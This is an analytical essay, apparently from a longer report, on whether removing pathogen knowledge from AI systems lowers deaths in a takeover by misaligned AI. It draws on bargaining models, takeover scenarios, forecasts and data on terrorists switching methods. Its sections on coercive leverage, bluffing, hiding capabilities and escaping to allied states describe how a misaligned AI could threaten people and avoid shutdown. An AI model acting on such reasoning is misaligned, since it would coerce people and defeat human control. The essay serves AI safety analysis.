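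In *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Koblentz argues that biological weapons make a poor strategic deterrent because they can't give a state an "assured" ability to inflict unacceptable damage. On the example's numbers, though, even a small chance of a billion deaths would give a misaligned system leverage. A government might be less willing to give in than the formula implies, since the weapon could well fail, but refusing would put its population at risk.

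Whether people concede to a threat depends partly on whether they believe the promise not to attack if they do. If an attack would kill 1 billion people, and they think it is 10% likely if they refuse and 9% likely if they concede, conceding would prevent 10 million expected deaths but cause 20 million, so they refuse.

False confidence that the knowledge has been removed is also dangerous. Suppose a developer persuades people that there is only a 4% chance that the system has the weapon, when the removal has failed and the true chance is 40%. They refuse the system's demands because they think the expected death toll from refusing is 10 million, when it is actually 100 million.

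### Goldstein's bargaining model

The worked example treats the demand as fixed. In practice, the two sides could negotiate, and since a fight would harm both, there should usually be some agreement that both prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks why negotiation might fail anyway. He applies a standard model of war to AI systems that have goals conflicting with ours, can reason about our responses, and have roughly human-level power. He excludes far stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing by fighting us.

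In the model, an AI side and humanity compete for a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the pot, and the winner takes what is left. The AI side wins with probability *p*, so on average it gets *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and humanity gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful deal has an extra *d* to divide and can leave both sides better off than war. For example, if the AI side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both.

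Deals can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a conflict. Suppose a conflict would destroy 20% of what is at stake, and the AI side puts its chance of winning at 70% while people put it at 40%. The AI side won't accept less than 56% of the total (70% of the remaining 80%), and people won't accept less than 48% (60% of the remaining 80%). Those shares add up to 104%, so no split satisfies both sides.

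Goldstein thinks such information failures are especially likely between humans and AIs. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of military victory, and there are no past wars between AIs and humans to learn from. AI systems may also behave unpredictably in new conditions. Some people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and so assume they are certain to win.

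Even when both sides agree about their chances of winning, they may not trust each other to keep a deal, which Goldstein calls a commitment problem. If AI systems are becoming more powerful, people can expect them to demand better terms later, so people have a reason to fight now. He compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a future shift in power. A deal that requires an AI system to accept an off-switch has the same problem, because the off-switch immediately makes the system weaker.

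Goldstein also thinks that an AI–human war would lack the shared limits that restrain many human wars. Countries have reasons to spare each other's cities and avoid certain weapons when both are vulnerable to the same attacks. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and pathogens may not affect them. If he is right, people couldn't count on the usual restraint about biological weapons, but removing knowledge of these weapons from AI systems would impose a technical limit instead.

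### What the model implies about hidden and weakened systems

Goldstein doesn't discuss knowledge removal. The implications below are derived from his model using invented numbers. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that war destroys a fifth of the pot.

If both sides know that a system is weak, its weakness gets it worse terms but doesn't make a deal harder to reach. In a deal, a system with a 50% chance of winning could get between 0.4 and 0.6 of what is at stake. If removing its weapons knowledge cuts that chance to 20%, it could get between 0.16 and 0.36, a range that is just as wide.

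Hidden abilities make it harder for people and an AI system to reach a deal. A system that is stronger than people realise will reject offers they think are fair. It could correct their mistake by revealing what it can do, but that might provoke the attack it wants to avoid. A hidden weakness makes a deal easier. If a developer secretly removes the system's weapons knowledge, and the system knows it is gone, people may still make concessions to prevent an attack with a weapon it no longer has.

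Suppose instead that people know about the removal and the system doesn't, as might happen if a developer had taught it false facts about viruses. People put the system's chance of winning a fight at 20%, while the system still believes it is 50%. The system demands at least 0.4 of what is at stake and people insist on at least 0.64. These add up to more than the whole, so no deal is possible, and the system fights with a 20% chance of winning.

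Removal could also make open conflict more likely by making it less destructive. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, however much they disagree about their chances of winning. If it would destroy only a fifth, no such deal exists when they disagree by more than 25 percentage points. People are more willing to confront a system that can't do much damage in return. This isn't necessarily bad, since the conflict might consist of technicians switching off a data centre.

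People have the strongest reason to attack a system that is weak now and will soon be strong. Suppose the two sides divide one pot of resources this year and another next year. War destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and the winner of a war this year takes what remains of both pots. The system has a 20% chance of winning this year and will have a 95% chance next year. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.28 pots. If they keep the peace, they can get at most all of this year's pot and 0.24 of next year's, because the system could expect 0.76 of next year's pot by fighting then. People therefore attack even if the system offers to give up everything this year. If removing weapons knowledge kept the system's chance next year down to 60%, peace could give people as much as 1.52 pots, and both sides could do better by settling.

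Removing the knowledge makes a system weaker, and whether people settle with it or attack it depends on how long they expect the weakness to last. If the knowledge stays removed, a lasting settlement is easier to reach. But if the system could regain it, any sign that it was doing so would give people reason to strike quickly, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The system would then have reason to hide its progress.

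### Bluffing

An AI system that has lost its knowledge of pathogens can still claim to have a pathogen. Bluffing is normal in bargaining. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* notes that leaders have reasons to exaggerate their resolve, and that in 1939 Stalin's negotiators spent several months trying to discover how much Finland would really give up. Goldstein expects bluffs to work better than usual between AIs and humans because people are so unsure what AI systems can do.

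The possibility of bluffing weakens the argument that removing weapons knowledge reduces a misaligned system's leverage, but it does less to weaken the argument that removal reduces deaths. If people believe a bluff, the system gets its concession whether or not it has the weapon. If they refuse, a system without the weapon can't carry out the threat. Removal can therefore reduce deaths from refused threats even when it doesn't reduce the system's leverage.

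Publicizing the removal would make bluffs less believable, particularly if outside experts had tested the model. It would also undermine any plan to keep information about the removal from the system. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* criticizes developers for training AI on public discussions of how to counter malicious AI, and compares this to handing an adversary our war plans. News of a removal could reach later models in the same way. A developer could tell governments in confidence, but the public might still panic at a threat that officials knew was a bluff.

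### Threats to infrastructure

A system without a pathogen might still threaten to shut down a power grid or lock a hospital's records. Supporters of removal would likely reply that these threats endanger fewer lives than a pathogen would, so the system should win smaller concessions by making them.

For a large demand, the reply is right. Suppose the system threatens a power cut that would kill 1 million people, and people think it is 50% likely to carry out the threat if they refuse. Refusing would lead to 500,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the 20 million from leaving the system running in the earlier example. They should refuse even if they are certain that it will attack. However, if the system could kill 100 million people with a cyberattack, the same 50% chance would mean 50 million expected deaths, and they would concede.

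Smaller threats also have advantages. An attacker can begin with a minor disruption, prove its ability, and stop when the target complies. Schelling observes that the threat from a tank may be too extreme for rioters to believe, and that a mildly electrified bumper can protect the tank better. He also recounts how President Truman made French troops leave part of northern Italy in 1945 by cutting off their army's supplies, which pressured de Gaulle without provoking a fight. Temporary cyberattacks could work similarly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data.

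Such threats may be strong enough to win small demands. If a system threatened to cut the power unless it got extra computing time, and granting that time would cause only 100,000 expected deaths, people would give in. Two hundred such concessions would cause as many expected deaths as leaving the system running in the main example. Schelling calls this gradual encroachment "salami tactics", because no single slice seems worth a fight.

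The number of lives at risk is also a poor guide to a threat's leverage when one person makes the decision. Shulman suggests that AI systems with enough access to computer networks could learn where individual leaders were and threaten to have them killed. A president might resist a threat to a distant city but yield to one against her own life. Governments can guard against this by sharing decisions among several people, but this would not reduce a threat against the whole population.

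### Offers of technology and alliance

Shulman gives as much attention to what a system could offer. A country that had fallen behind in AI might host an escaped system in return for technology, fearing that a rival would accept if it refused. He compares the system to the Spanish conquistadors, who were few and overthrew the Aztec empire mainly with the help of local allies, whom they later subjugated. Patel doubts that even China or Russia would be foolish enough to accept the bargain. Shulman answers that an AI could argue persuasively and combine rewards with threats.

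Removing mass-casualty knowledge leaves most of these offers in place but takes away the threat that accompanies them. A country that turned the system down would lose the technology but wouldn't have to fear a pandemic. That should make refusing easier, although competition between countries might still push one of them to accept.

A system that doesn't know how to make a mass-casualty weapon could still gain the protection of one by allying with a country that has it. Shulman mentions North Korea, China and Russia as possible hosts, and all three have nuclear weapons. Other governments would hesitate to bomb a data centre in any of them, and a conflict over the system could kill as many people as the pathogen.

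### How leverage affects the chance of takeover

Offers and cyberattacks are serious but incomplete substitutes for a pathogen. An offer requires a willing partner. A threat to infrastructure is unlikely to stop people from shutting down a system they believe is about to take over, whereas a believable threat to kill a billion people might. Mass-casualty knowledge therefore seems most valuable as leverage in the situation Shulman describes, where people have discovered the danger and can still act.

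This leverage connects the two quantities that the severity argument separates. Suppose a system's takeover attempt succeeds 20% of the time if people hesitate and 5% of the time if they shut the system down at once. If the threat of a pathogen makes them hesitate in 60% of attempts, the chance of success is 14%. If removing the weapons knowledge reduces that to 20% of attempts, the chance of success falls to 8%, even if no system would have released a pathogen.

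If the probability of a takeover attempt is 10%, as in the route model, removal lowers the chance of takeover from 1.4% to 0.8%. If every takeover eventually killed all 8 billion people, that would save 48 million expected lives. Removal can therefore matter even if all takeovers are equally deadly, as long as people know about it and trust it enough to act. Removal would lose much of this value against a system with a nuclear-armed host, because people would hesitate to attack whether or not the system knew any virology.

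## Scenario studies and expert estimates of how many would die

The number of people a weapon can kill affects both how much leverage it would give a misaligned AI and how many lives could be saved by removing knowledge of it from AI systems. Records of past use help in estimating that number for some weapons, but the evidence for weapons that have never been used consists of scenarios, arguments and expert guesses.

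### Contagion and poison

A chemical weapon kills only people its agent reaches, so killing twice as many generally takes about twice as much agent. Armies in the First World War released roughly 124,000 tonnes of chemical agents, which killed about 90,000 people, or more than a tonne per death. Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000. An accidental leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984, and some estimates that include later deaths exceed 15,000.

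If each person infected with a contagious pathogen infects two others, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. The spread slows as people become immune, but in the simplest textbook model the disease still infects about 80% of the population. If it killed 2% of those it infected, it would kill about 130 million people at the current world population.

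The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed about 50 million people, though estimates run from 17 million to 100 million. The world then had fewer than 2 billion people, so 50 million deaths would be equivalent to more than 200 million today. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. COVID-19 killed only a small fraction of those who caught it, yet the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

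Poison gas has killed millions only where the killers already held their victims captive. The Nazis murdered more than two million people in gas chambers after imprisoning and transporting them. An AI system that could hold a whole population captive would already have taken over.

Removing knowledge of chemical weapons should therefore save far fewer lives than removing knowledge of pathogens. If a chemical attack killed 10,000 people and a pandemic killed 500 million, chemical attacks would have to be 50,000 times as common to add as much to expected deaths. The record offers little support for the worry that a developer might remove virology and leave an almost equally deadly chemical route. Removing chemistry may still be worthwhile, because an attack that kills thousands is a disaster, and a threat of one might win small concessions. But chemical knowledge is useful across industry,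 and a developer who can give up only some of a model's abilities should start with pathogens.

### Routes that need little or no weapons biology

Mirror life might, at worst, do even more damage than an ordinary pathogen. It would consist of cells built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use, and nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, though they thought such bacteria were probably at least a decade away. If the bacteria spread through crops and wild plants as well as people, they could conceivably kill everyone. That possibility rests on reasoning about immune systems, and there has been no outbreak to check it against. Knowledge removal is also awkward here because the training data contain no working recipe to delete. A developer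 would have to remove the background biology from which a system might work one out.

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. A modern nuclear war could kill many more through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. The worst nuclear war could therefore kill at least roughly as many people as the worst pandemic. An AI system would have difficulty getting access to nuclear weapons because states guard them closely, and removing biology knowledge from its weights doesn't change that.

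No confirmed cyberattack has killed people in large numbers. Hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours. Longer outages have killed people. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without electricity, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A blackout that lasted months across a continent would interrupt water, food and medicine and might kill millions, but there is no past example from which to estimate the toll. The toll would depend heavily on how quickly people could make repairs while the attacker was still active.

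There would be no fixed limit on how many people an automated army could kill. Human armies, and the famine and disease that accompanied them, killed more than 70 million people in the Second World War. In Rwanda in 1994, at least 500,000 people were murdered in about 100 days, many of them with machetes. Robots would not refuse orders as human soldiers might, so a misaligned system could keep them killing for as long as it chose. However, the system would first need enough robots to defeat human forces, and by then it would be close to a takeover.

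The ceilings in this table are rough judgements from the public record:

| Route | Example from the record | Rough damage ceiling | Effect of removing biological and chemical weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic pathogen | About 50 million deaths (influenza, 1918–19) | Billions | Large, if the removal holds |
| Mirror life | None | Possibly everyone | Uncertain, as no recipe exists |
| Chemical weapon | About 90,000 deaths (First World War) | Thousands to tens of thousands per attack | Complete, but few lives at stake |
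| Nuclear war | 110,000 to 210,000 deaths (Hiroshima and Nagasaki) | Billions, mostly from famine | None |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | No large death toll | Unknown, perhaps millions | None |
| Automated army | None; human armies have killed tens of millions | Everyone, given time and control | None |

If a system could use all of these routes, it could still kill billions of people through nuclear war after its knowledge of pathogens was removed. Removing that knowledge could nevertheless greatly reduce the expected number of deaths, because it may be much easier for a system running on ordinary servers to have a pathogen made than to gain control of a nuclear arsenal.

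### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

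The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) describes three ways the team considered that an AI might bring about their use: a government might build AI into its launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or an AI might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because humans are too numerous and too widely spread for all of them to be killed.

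The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But he thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected. The AI's main difficulty would be the communities that isolated themselves, which it would have to find and kill by other means. In the report's more cautious wording, quoted by The Sociable, RAND could neither establish that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

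Ordinary carbon emissions would not make the Earth uninhabitable, since people could move towards the poles, but much more powerful greenhouse gases might. According to Scientific American, Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons would be enough, which is less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year. This is the only chemical route that could kill as many people as a pathogen could. It would need heavy industry and years of concealment. Removing knowledge of chemical weapons wouldn't prevent it, because it relies on knowledge of ordinary manufacturing. The report says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in this scenario.

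Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any of the three routes: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep going without people to maintain it. Specialist knowledge isn't on this list, although the pathogen scenario also requires the AI to design, obtain and spread the pathogens. If Vermeer is right, removing specialist knowledge would block the pathogen route, but an AI that lacked any of the four requirements would fail at all three routes anyway.

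The severity argument requires far less than extinction. A nuclear war that spared a tenth of humanity would kill billions without causing extinction, and so would a pandemic that spared one person in ten thousand. The RAND team also concluded that extinction in these scenarios would require an actor who intended it. Mass death could happen without that intent, because a system that released a pathogen to cause confusion would have little control over how far the pathogen spread.

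The report suggests that an attacker could also combine weapons, and that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. A system without the pathogen would have to do nearly all of the killing by other means, so removing knowledge of pathogens could matter even in an attack that mainly used other weapons.

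*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that killing everyone is easy once humans have lost control, even with simple technology. An AI in charge could order part of the population to kill the rest, as has happened on a smaller scale in past genocides, and it would have no time limit. This is a good reply to RAND's confidence about extinction, but it applies only once the AI is in control. The obstacles RAND describes matter most before then, while people can still defend themselves and isolate communities. That is also when a lack of weapons knowledge could hinder a system most.

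### A story in which a cure buys surrender

Josh Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) describes a fictional takeover in which a pathogen causes most of the deaths and the promise of a cure persuades survivors to surrender. Clymer says the story is not a prediction, and that he does not expect progress to be so fast or AI to be so hard to control.

A cure makes the pathogen more useful to the system. It gives people an immediate reason to give in, and a reason to keep obeying if they need repeated doses. It also lets the system choose who survives, including workers it still needs. Removing knowledge of the relevant biology would take away both the weapon and the cure. But developers would be reluctant to remove it, because knowing how to treat a new disease is among the most valuable things a model can contribute to medicine.

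The story is weak evidence about what would happen. Clymer admits that he hadn't seriously studied biology since high school and that his guesses are probably far off. Before the war begins, the AI in his story has secretly taken over its developer's data centres and spread to other countries, and it does research many times faster than human experts. A system in that position could probably relearn whatever its developer had removed, so the story is a better illustration of how a pathogen might help in a takeover than of how removal might prevent one.

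### Greenblatt's estimate

The most detailed estimate of deaths in an AI takeover comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of the people then alive will die on average, and that there is a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He counts changes to a person's mind as death if the person would consider them as bad as dying, and he counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

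Industrial expansion would be the largest cause of death. An AI with effectively all power might build on such a scale that it boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a side effect. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if the AI had no reason at all to keep people alive. But even a very weak reason might be enough, because keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

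He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a weak reason to spare people at about 85%. It might care slightly about people because of its training, or others who do care, such as aliens it later met, might reward it for sparing them. He then allows roughly a 20% chance that a weak reason wouldn't suffice. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a lot to it, several AIs might be racing each other to expand, or an AI might never act on something it cared about so little. These figures give about a 70% chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. Some AIs might also care about people a good deal, or have no wish to expand quickly.

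After these adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Expected deaths from this cause are about 30% of humanity, half from extinction and half from outcomes in which some people survive.

The possibility that an AI would actively want to kill people adds little to the risk. Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with strange preferences about them, or some other power might want it to harm them. Greenblatt estimates an 8% chance that such motives would cause many deaths and a 4% chance that they would cause extinction.

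The third cause is the takeover itself. Killing many people might make a takeover more likely to succeed or help an AI keep power afterwards. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. The death toll could also be close to zero, partly because an AI might need human allies for a time.

### How much of this removal could prevent

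Knowledge removal can reduce only the deaths from the takeover itself. An AI that held all power could relearn virology, and its expansion could cause extinction without virology, for example by boiling the oceans. Greenblatt's 25% applies to the 85% of cases in which expansion doesn't cause extinction, so the most that removal could prevent is 0.85 × 25%, or about 21 percentage points. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 1.7 billion lives per takeover.

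Even this figure is too high, because some of the people spared during the takeover would die in the expansion that followed. On Greenblatt's figures, expansion kills roughly one person in six outside the extinction cases. If the two causes are independent, the saving falls to about 18 points. This is consistent with his total, since 30 points from expansion and 18 from the takeover add up to 48, and an active wish to kill could account for most of the remainder.

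Removing weapons knowledge could reduce only the biological and chemical share of the 21 points, and Redwood Research doesn't divide the deaths by weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that pathogens cause two-thirds of them, and that a system without pathogens would use methods that kill a quarter as many people. Removal would then prevent about 10.6 points, or 850 million deaths per takeover, before any allowance for later deaths. If the chance of a takeover were 2%, the expected saving would be 17 million lives. If pathogens caused only a tenth of the deaths, the expected saving would be about 2.6 million.

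These figures leave out part of the benefit of removing weapons knowledge. Greenblatt's estimate is conditional on a takeover, so it includes deaths from failed attempts only if a takeover eventually follows. It omits deaths from failed attempts when people stay in control, and removal may help most in those cases.

He doesn't discuss knowledge removal, but several of his remarks support the severity argument. He thinks less powerful AIs are more likely to kill a large share of people, because they would find it harder to be confident of taking over without doing so. He also thinks that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass deaths, for example in a pandemic. He adds that measures that don't prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. Roger expects removal to work against less powerful AIs.

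Greenblatt says that whether a takeover kills 25% of people or 90% shouldn't much change what people with typical views on the subject do, because humanity loses control of its future either way. This is reasonable for someone choosing between, say, alignment research and biosecurity. It is less persuasive for a developer who could remove weapons knowledge with little downside, since a difference of even one percentage point is 80 million lives if a takeover happens.

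### If everyone dies by any route

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and that a superintelligence with other goals would use the Earth's matter and energy to pursue them, leaving nothing for people. They don't claim to know how it would win, but compare the situation to chess, where a player can be sure of losing to a far stronger opponent without being able to predict the moves.

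In a 2022 essay quoted by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a superintelligent system looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. If so, removing knowledge of a list of dangerous weapons would be of little use, because a superintelligence denied one pathogen could invent another, or a method that no human has thought of. Removal could save lives only when weaker systems tried to kill people and failed.

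Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all power and no concern for people would end up killing them, but he disagrees about how likely an AI is to care a little. A reader who commented on his notes shared the general reasoning but couldn't put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" above 10–15%. If expansion then caused extinction in 85% of takeovers, removal could affect at most 0.15 × 25%, or just under 4 percentage points. The case for removal as a way to save lives in successful takeovers therefore depends heavily on whether an AI would care about people at all, a question unrelated to biology.

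Neither side has strong evidence on that question, because Greenblatt's 85% and the reader's 10–15% are both guesses about minds that don't exist yet. But the argument that everyone dies whatever route the AI takes is most convincing for a superintelligence. It applies much less to a system that can cause a pandemic but can't run an economy without people.

### Systems that still need people

AI Impacts argues that such a system would doom itself by killing everyone, even if it won the conflict. Its servers need electricity from power stations that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Much of the knowledge this takes is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

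According to the post, the system could try to learn all these skills beforehand, but it would have to test them to be sure, and humans would notice an AI making its own semiconductors more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It might instead persuade or force the people it needs to work for it, but it would then have to keep control of a large workforce in many countries. A system with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seek power. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might still kill everyone and itself, just as some people commit murder-suicide.

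One reader objected that the post never really tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious ways to make it easier, such as stockpiling chips or building robots openly under a commercial pretext. These steps might shorten the AI's dependence, though they wouldn't end it at once. RAND's report nevertheless supports the basic point. The Sociable quotes its judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once a pandemic had killed enough people.

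A system that depends on people has a reason to avoid killing nearly everyone, but it could still kill a great many. The influenza of 1918–19 killed perhaps 3% of the world's people, and factories and power stations kept running. A system might accept a similar toll if it expected the confusion to help it. But it couldn't be sure that the disease would stop at 3%, so a cautious system might avoid pathogens altogether. Removing the knowledge would then save few lives, because the system wouldn't have used it.

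A weaker AI therefore has more reason to kill people in order to win, as Greenblatt says, but also more reason to keep people alive afterwards. Removing weapons knowledge matters most for systems that are too weak to win without mass deaths but able to survive the deaths they cause, or wrongly confident that they could.

### What forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute has run surveys relevant to parts of the argument. One was its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, it included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

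The tournament asked separately about catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans died within five years, and extinction meant that the cause wiped out humanity or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Forecasters estimated the chance of each from AI and from nuclear weapons by 2100. Because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, the institute asked about engineered pathogens only in a separate survey afterwards. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports those answers. The table shows median estimates, with the ratio of the two medians in the last column:

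| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Engineered pathogens, biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was several times as likely as extinction from AI. If the medians are a fair guide, most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, so there would be room to make them less deadly. But in an older survey, at a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people by 2100 and also a 5% chance of causing extinction. For engineered pandemics, *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* gives the corresponding figures as 10% and 2%. The 2008 participants apparently thought,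 as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

The tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe at the death of 10 per cent of the population, about 800 million people today, so a failed attempt that killed 500 million wouldn't count. The question also didn't separate deaths from a takeover by misaligned AIs from deaths caused by people using AI to kill, or separate deaths by weapon. Forecasters who doubted the extinction estimates pointed out, as RAND later did, that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Those who took the risk more seriously named biological and nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and attacks on supply chains as possible methods, but didn't estimate how much of the risk came from each.

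The two groups differed a hundredfold on extinction from engineered pathogens, so the tournament gives little guidance on how high that ceiling is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that debate changed few participants' minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Readers of the announcement also pointed to an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters, but nobody in the discussion could say by how much.

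The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters, who estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts at solving practical problems in virology experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of leading virologists on a test of this ability by April 2025.

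Participants also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protection against jailbreaks and a law requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The summary also mentions a requirement that companies keep the weights of their most advanced models private.

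These estimates change with new evidence. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe one trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with models completed the three main tasks, against nearly 7% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 27% with models and 12% without. After they learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This meant an outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that killed 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. When forecasters imagined a later trial in which models made novices five times as successful, their estimate roughly doubled.

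None of these surveys measured the effect of knowledge removal on a misaligned system. Tournament participants estimated how likely AI was to kill a given share of humanity, and respondents to the later surveys answered questions about epidemics that people cause. The 2025 study's finding that safeguards could cancel most of the added risk doesn't easily apply to a misaligned system, because protection against jailbreaks restrains a model's users, not the model itself. Screening by DNA suppliers might still hinder a misaligned system, which would have to get its materials from someone.

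## Records of human attackers who lost a weapon

Nobody has observed a misaligned AI system lose a way of killing large numbers of people, so the nearest evidence comes from human attackers. Airport security made hijacking harder in the 1970s, and economists have counted the attacks that terrorists carried out instead. Criminologists have compared gun assaults with knife assaults and studied whether offenders move elsewhere when someone blocks their usual crime. These records bear on two terms of the route model: the share of attempts that shift to another route, and the number of people each route kills.

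### Metal detectors and hijackings

US airports began screening all passengers in January 1973. Landes (1978) reports in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that hijackings then declined substantially, and that the authorities caught every offender from 1973 to 1976.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked whether terrorists had switched to other attacks. They applied vector autoregression and intervention analysis together to quarterly counts of each kind of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988. Vector autoregression predicts the count of one kind of attack from recent counts of every kind, which allows for the ordinary tendency of, say, kidnappings and hijackings to rise and fall together. Intervention analysis adds a variable that is zero before a policy begins and one afterwards. Its coefficient estimates how far the count moved from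 what the earlier pattern would predict.

After the detectors arrived, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages) rose. When governments fortified their embassies, barricade missions fell and, in the long run, assassinations rose.

A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security and found about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website. The combined change was not statistically significant, so the review doesn't support the idea that total attacks fell, though it doesn't prove that they stayed the same. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* similarly describes Enders's own finding as a one-for-one switch into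 kidnappings and other hostage-taking.

Four of the five studies behind these figures used data from the same two decades, so they are closer to one test repeated than to five separate tests. Some of the fall in hijackings may also be due to changes other than detectors. According to Landes, hijackers sentenced between 1972 and 1974 received almost 30 years on average, and in February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers.

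More importantly, the studies mostly count attacks, while the severity argument is about deaths. Many hijackings of the period ended with everyone alive, whereas a successful assassination kills at least one person. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents, but the harm to people was greater. This is a real example of the danger illustrated earlier with invented numbers, that a blocked attacker turns to a deadlier method.

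Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors came in, and found a less uniform response. Some attacks moved to another method or target (displacement), and attacks that the detectors couldn't stop also became rarer in some cases (diffusion of benefits).

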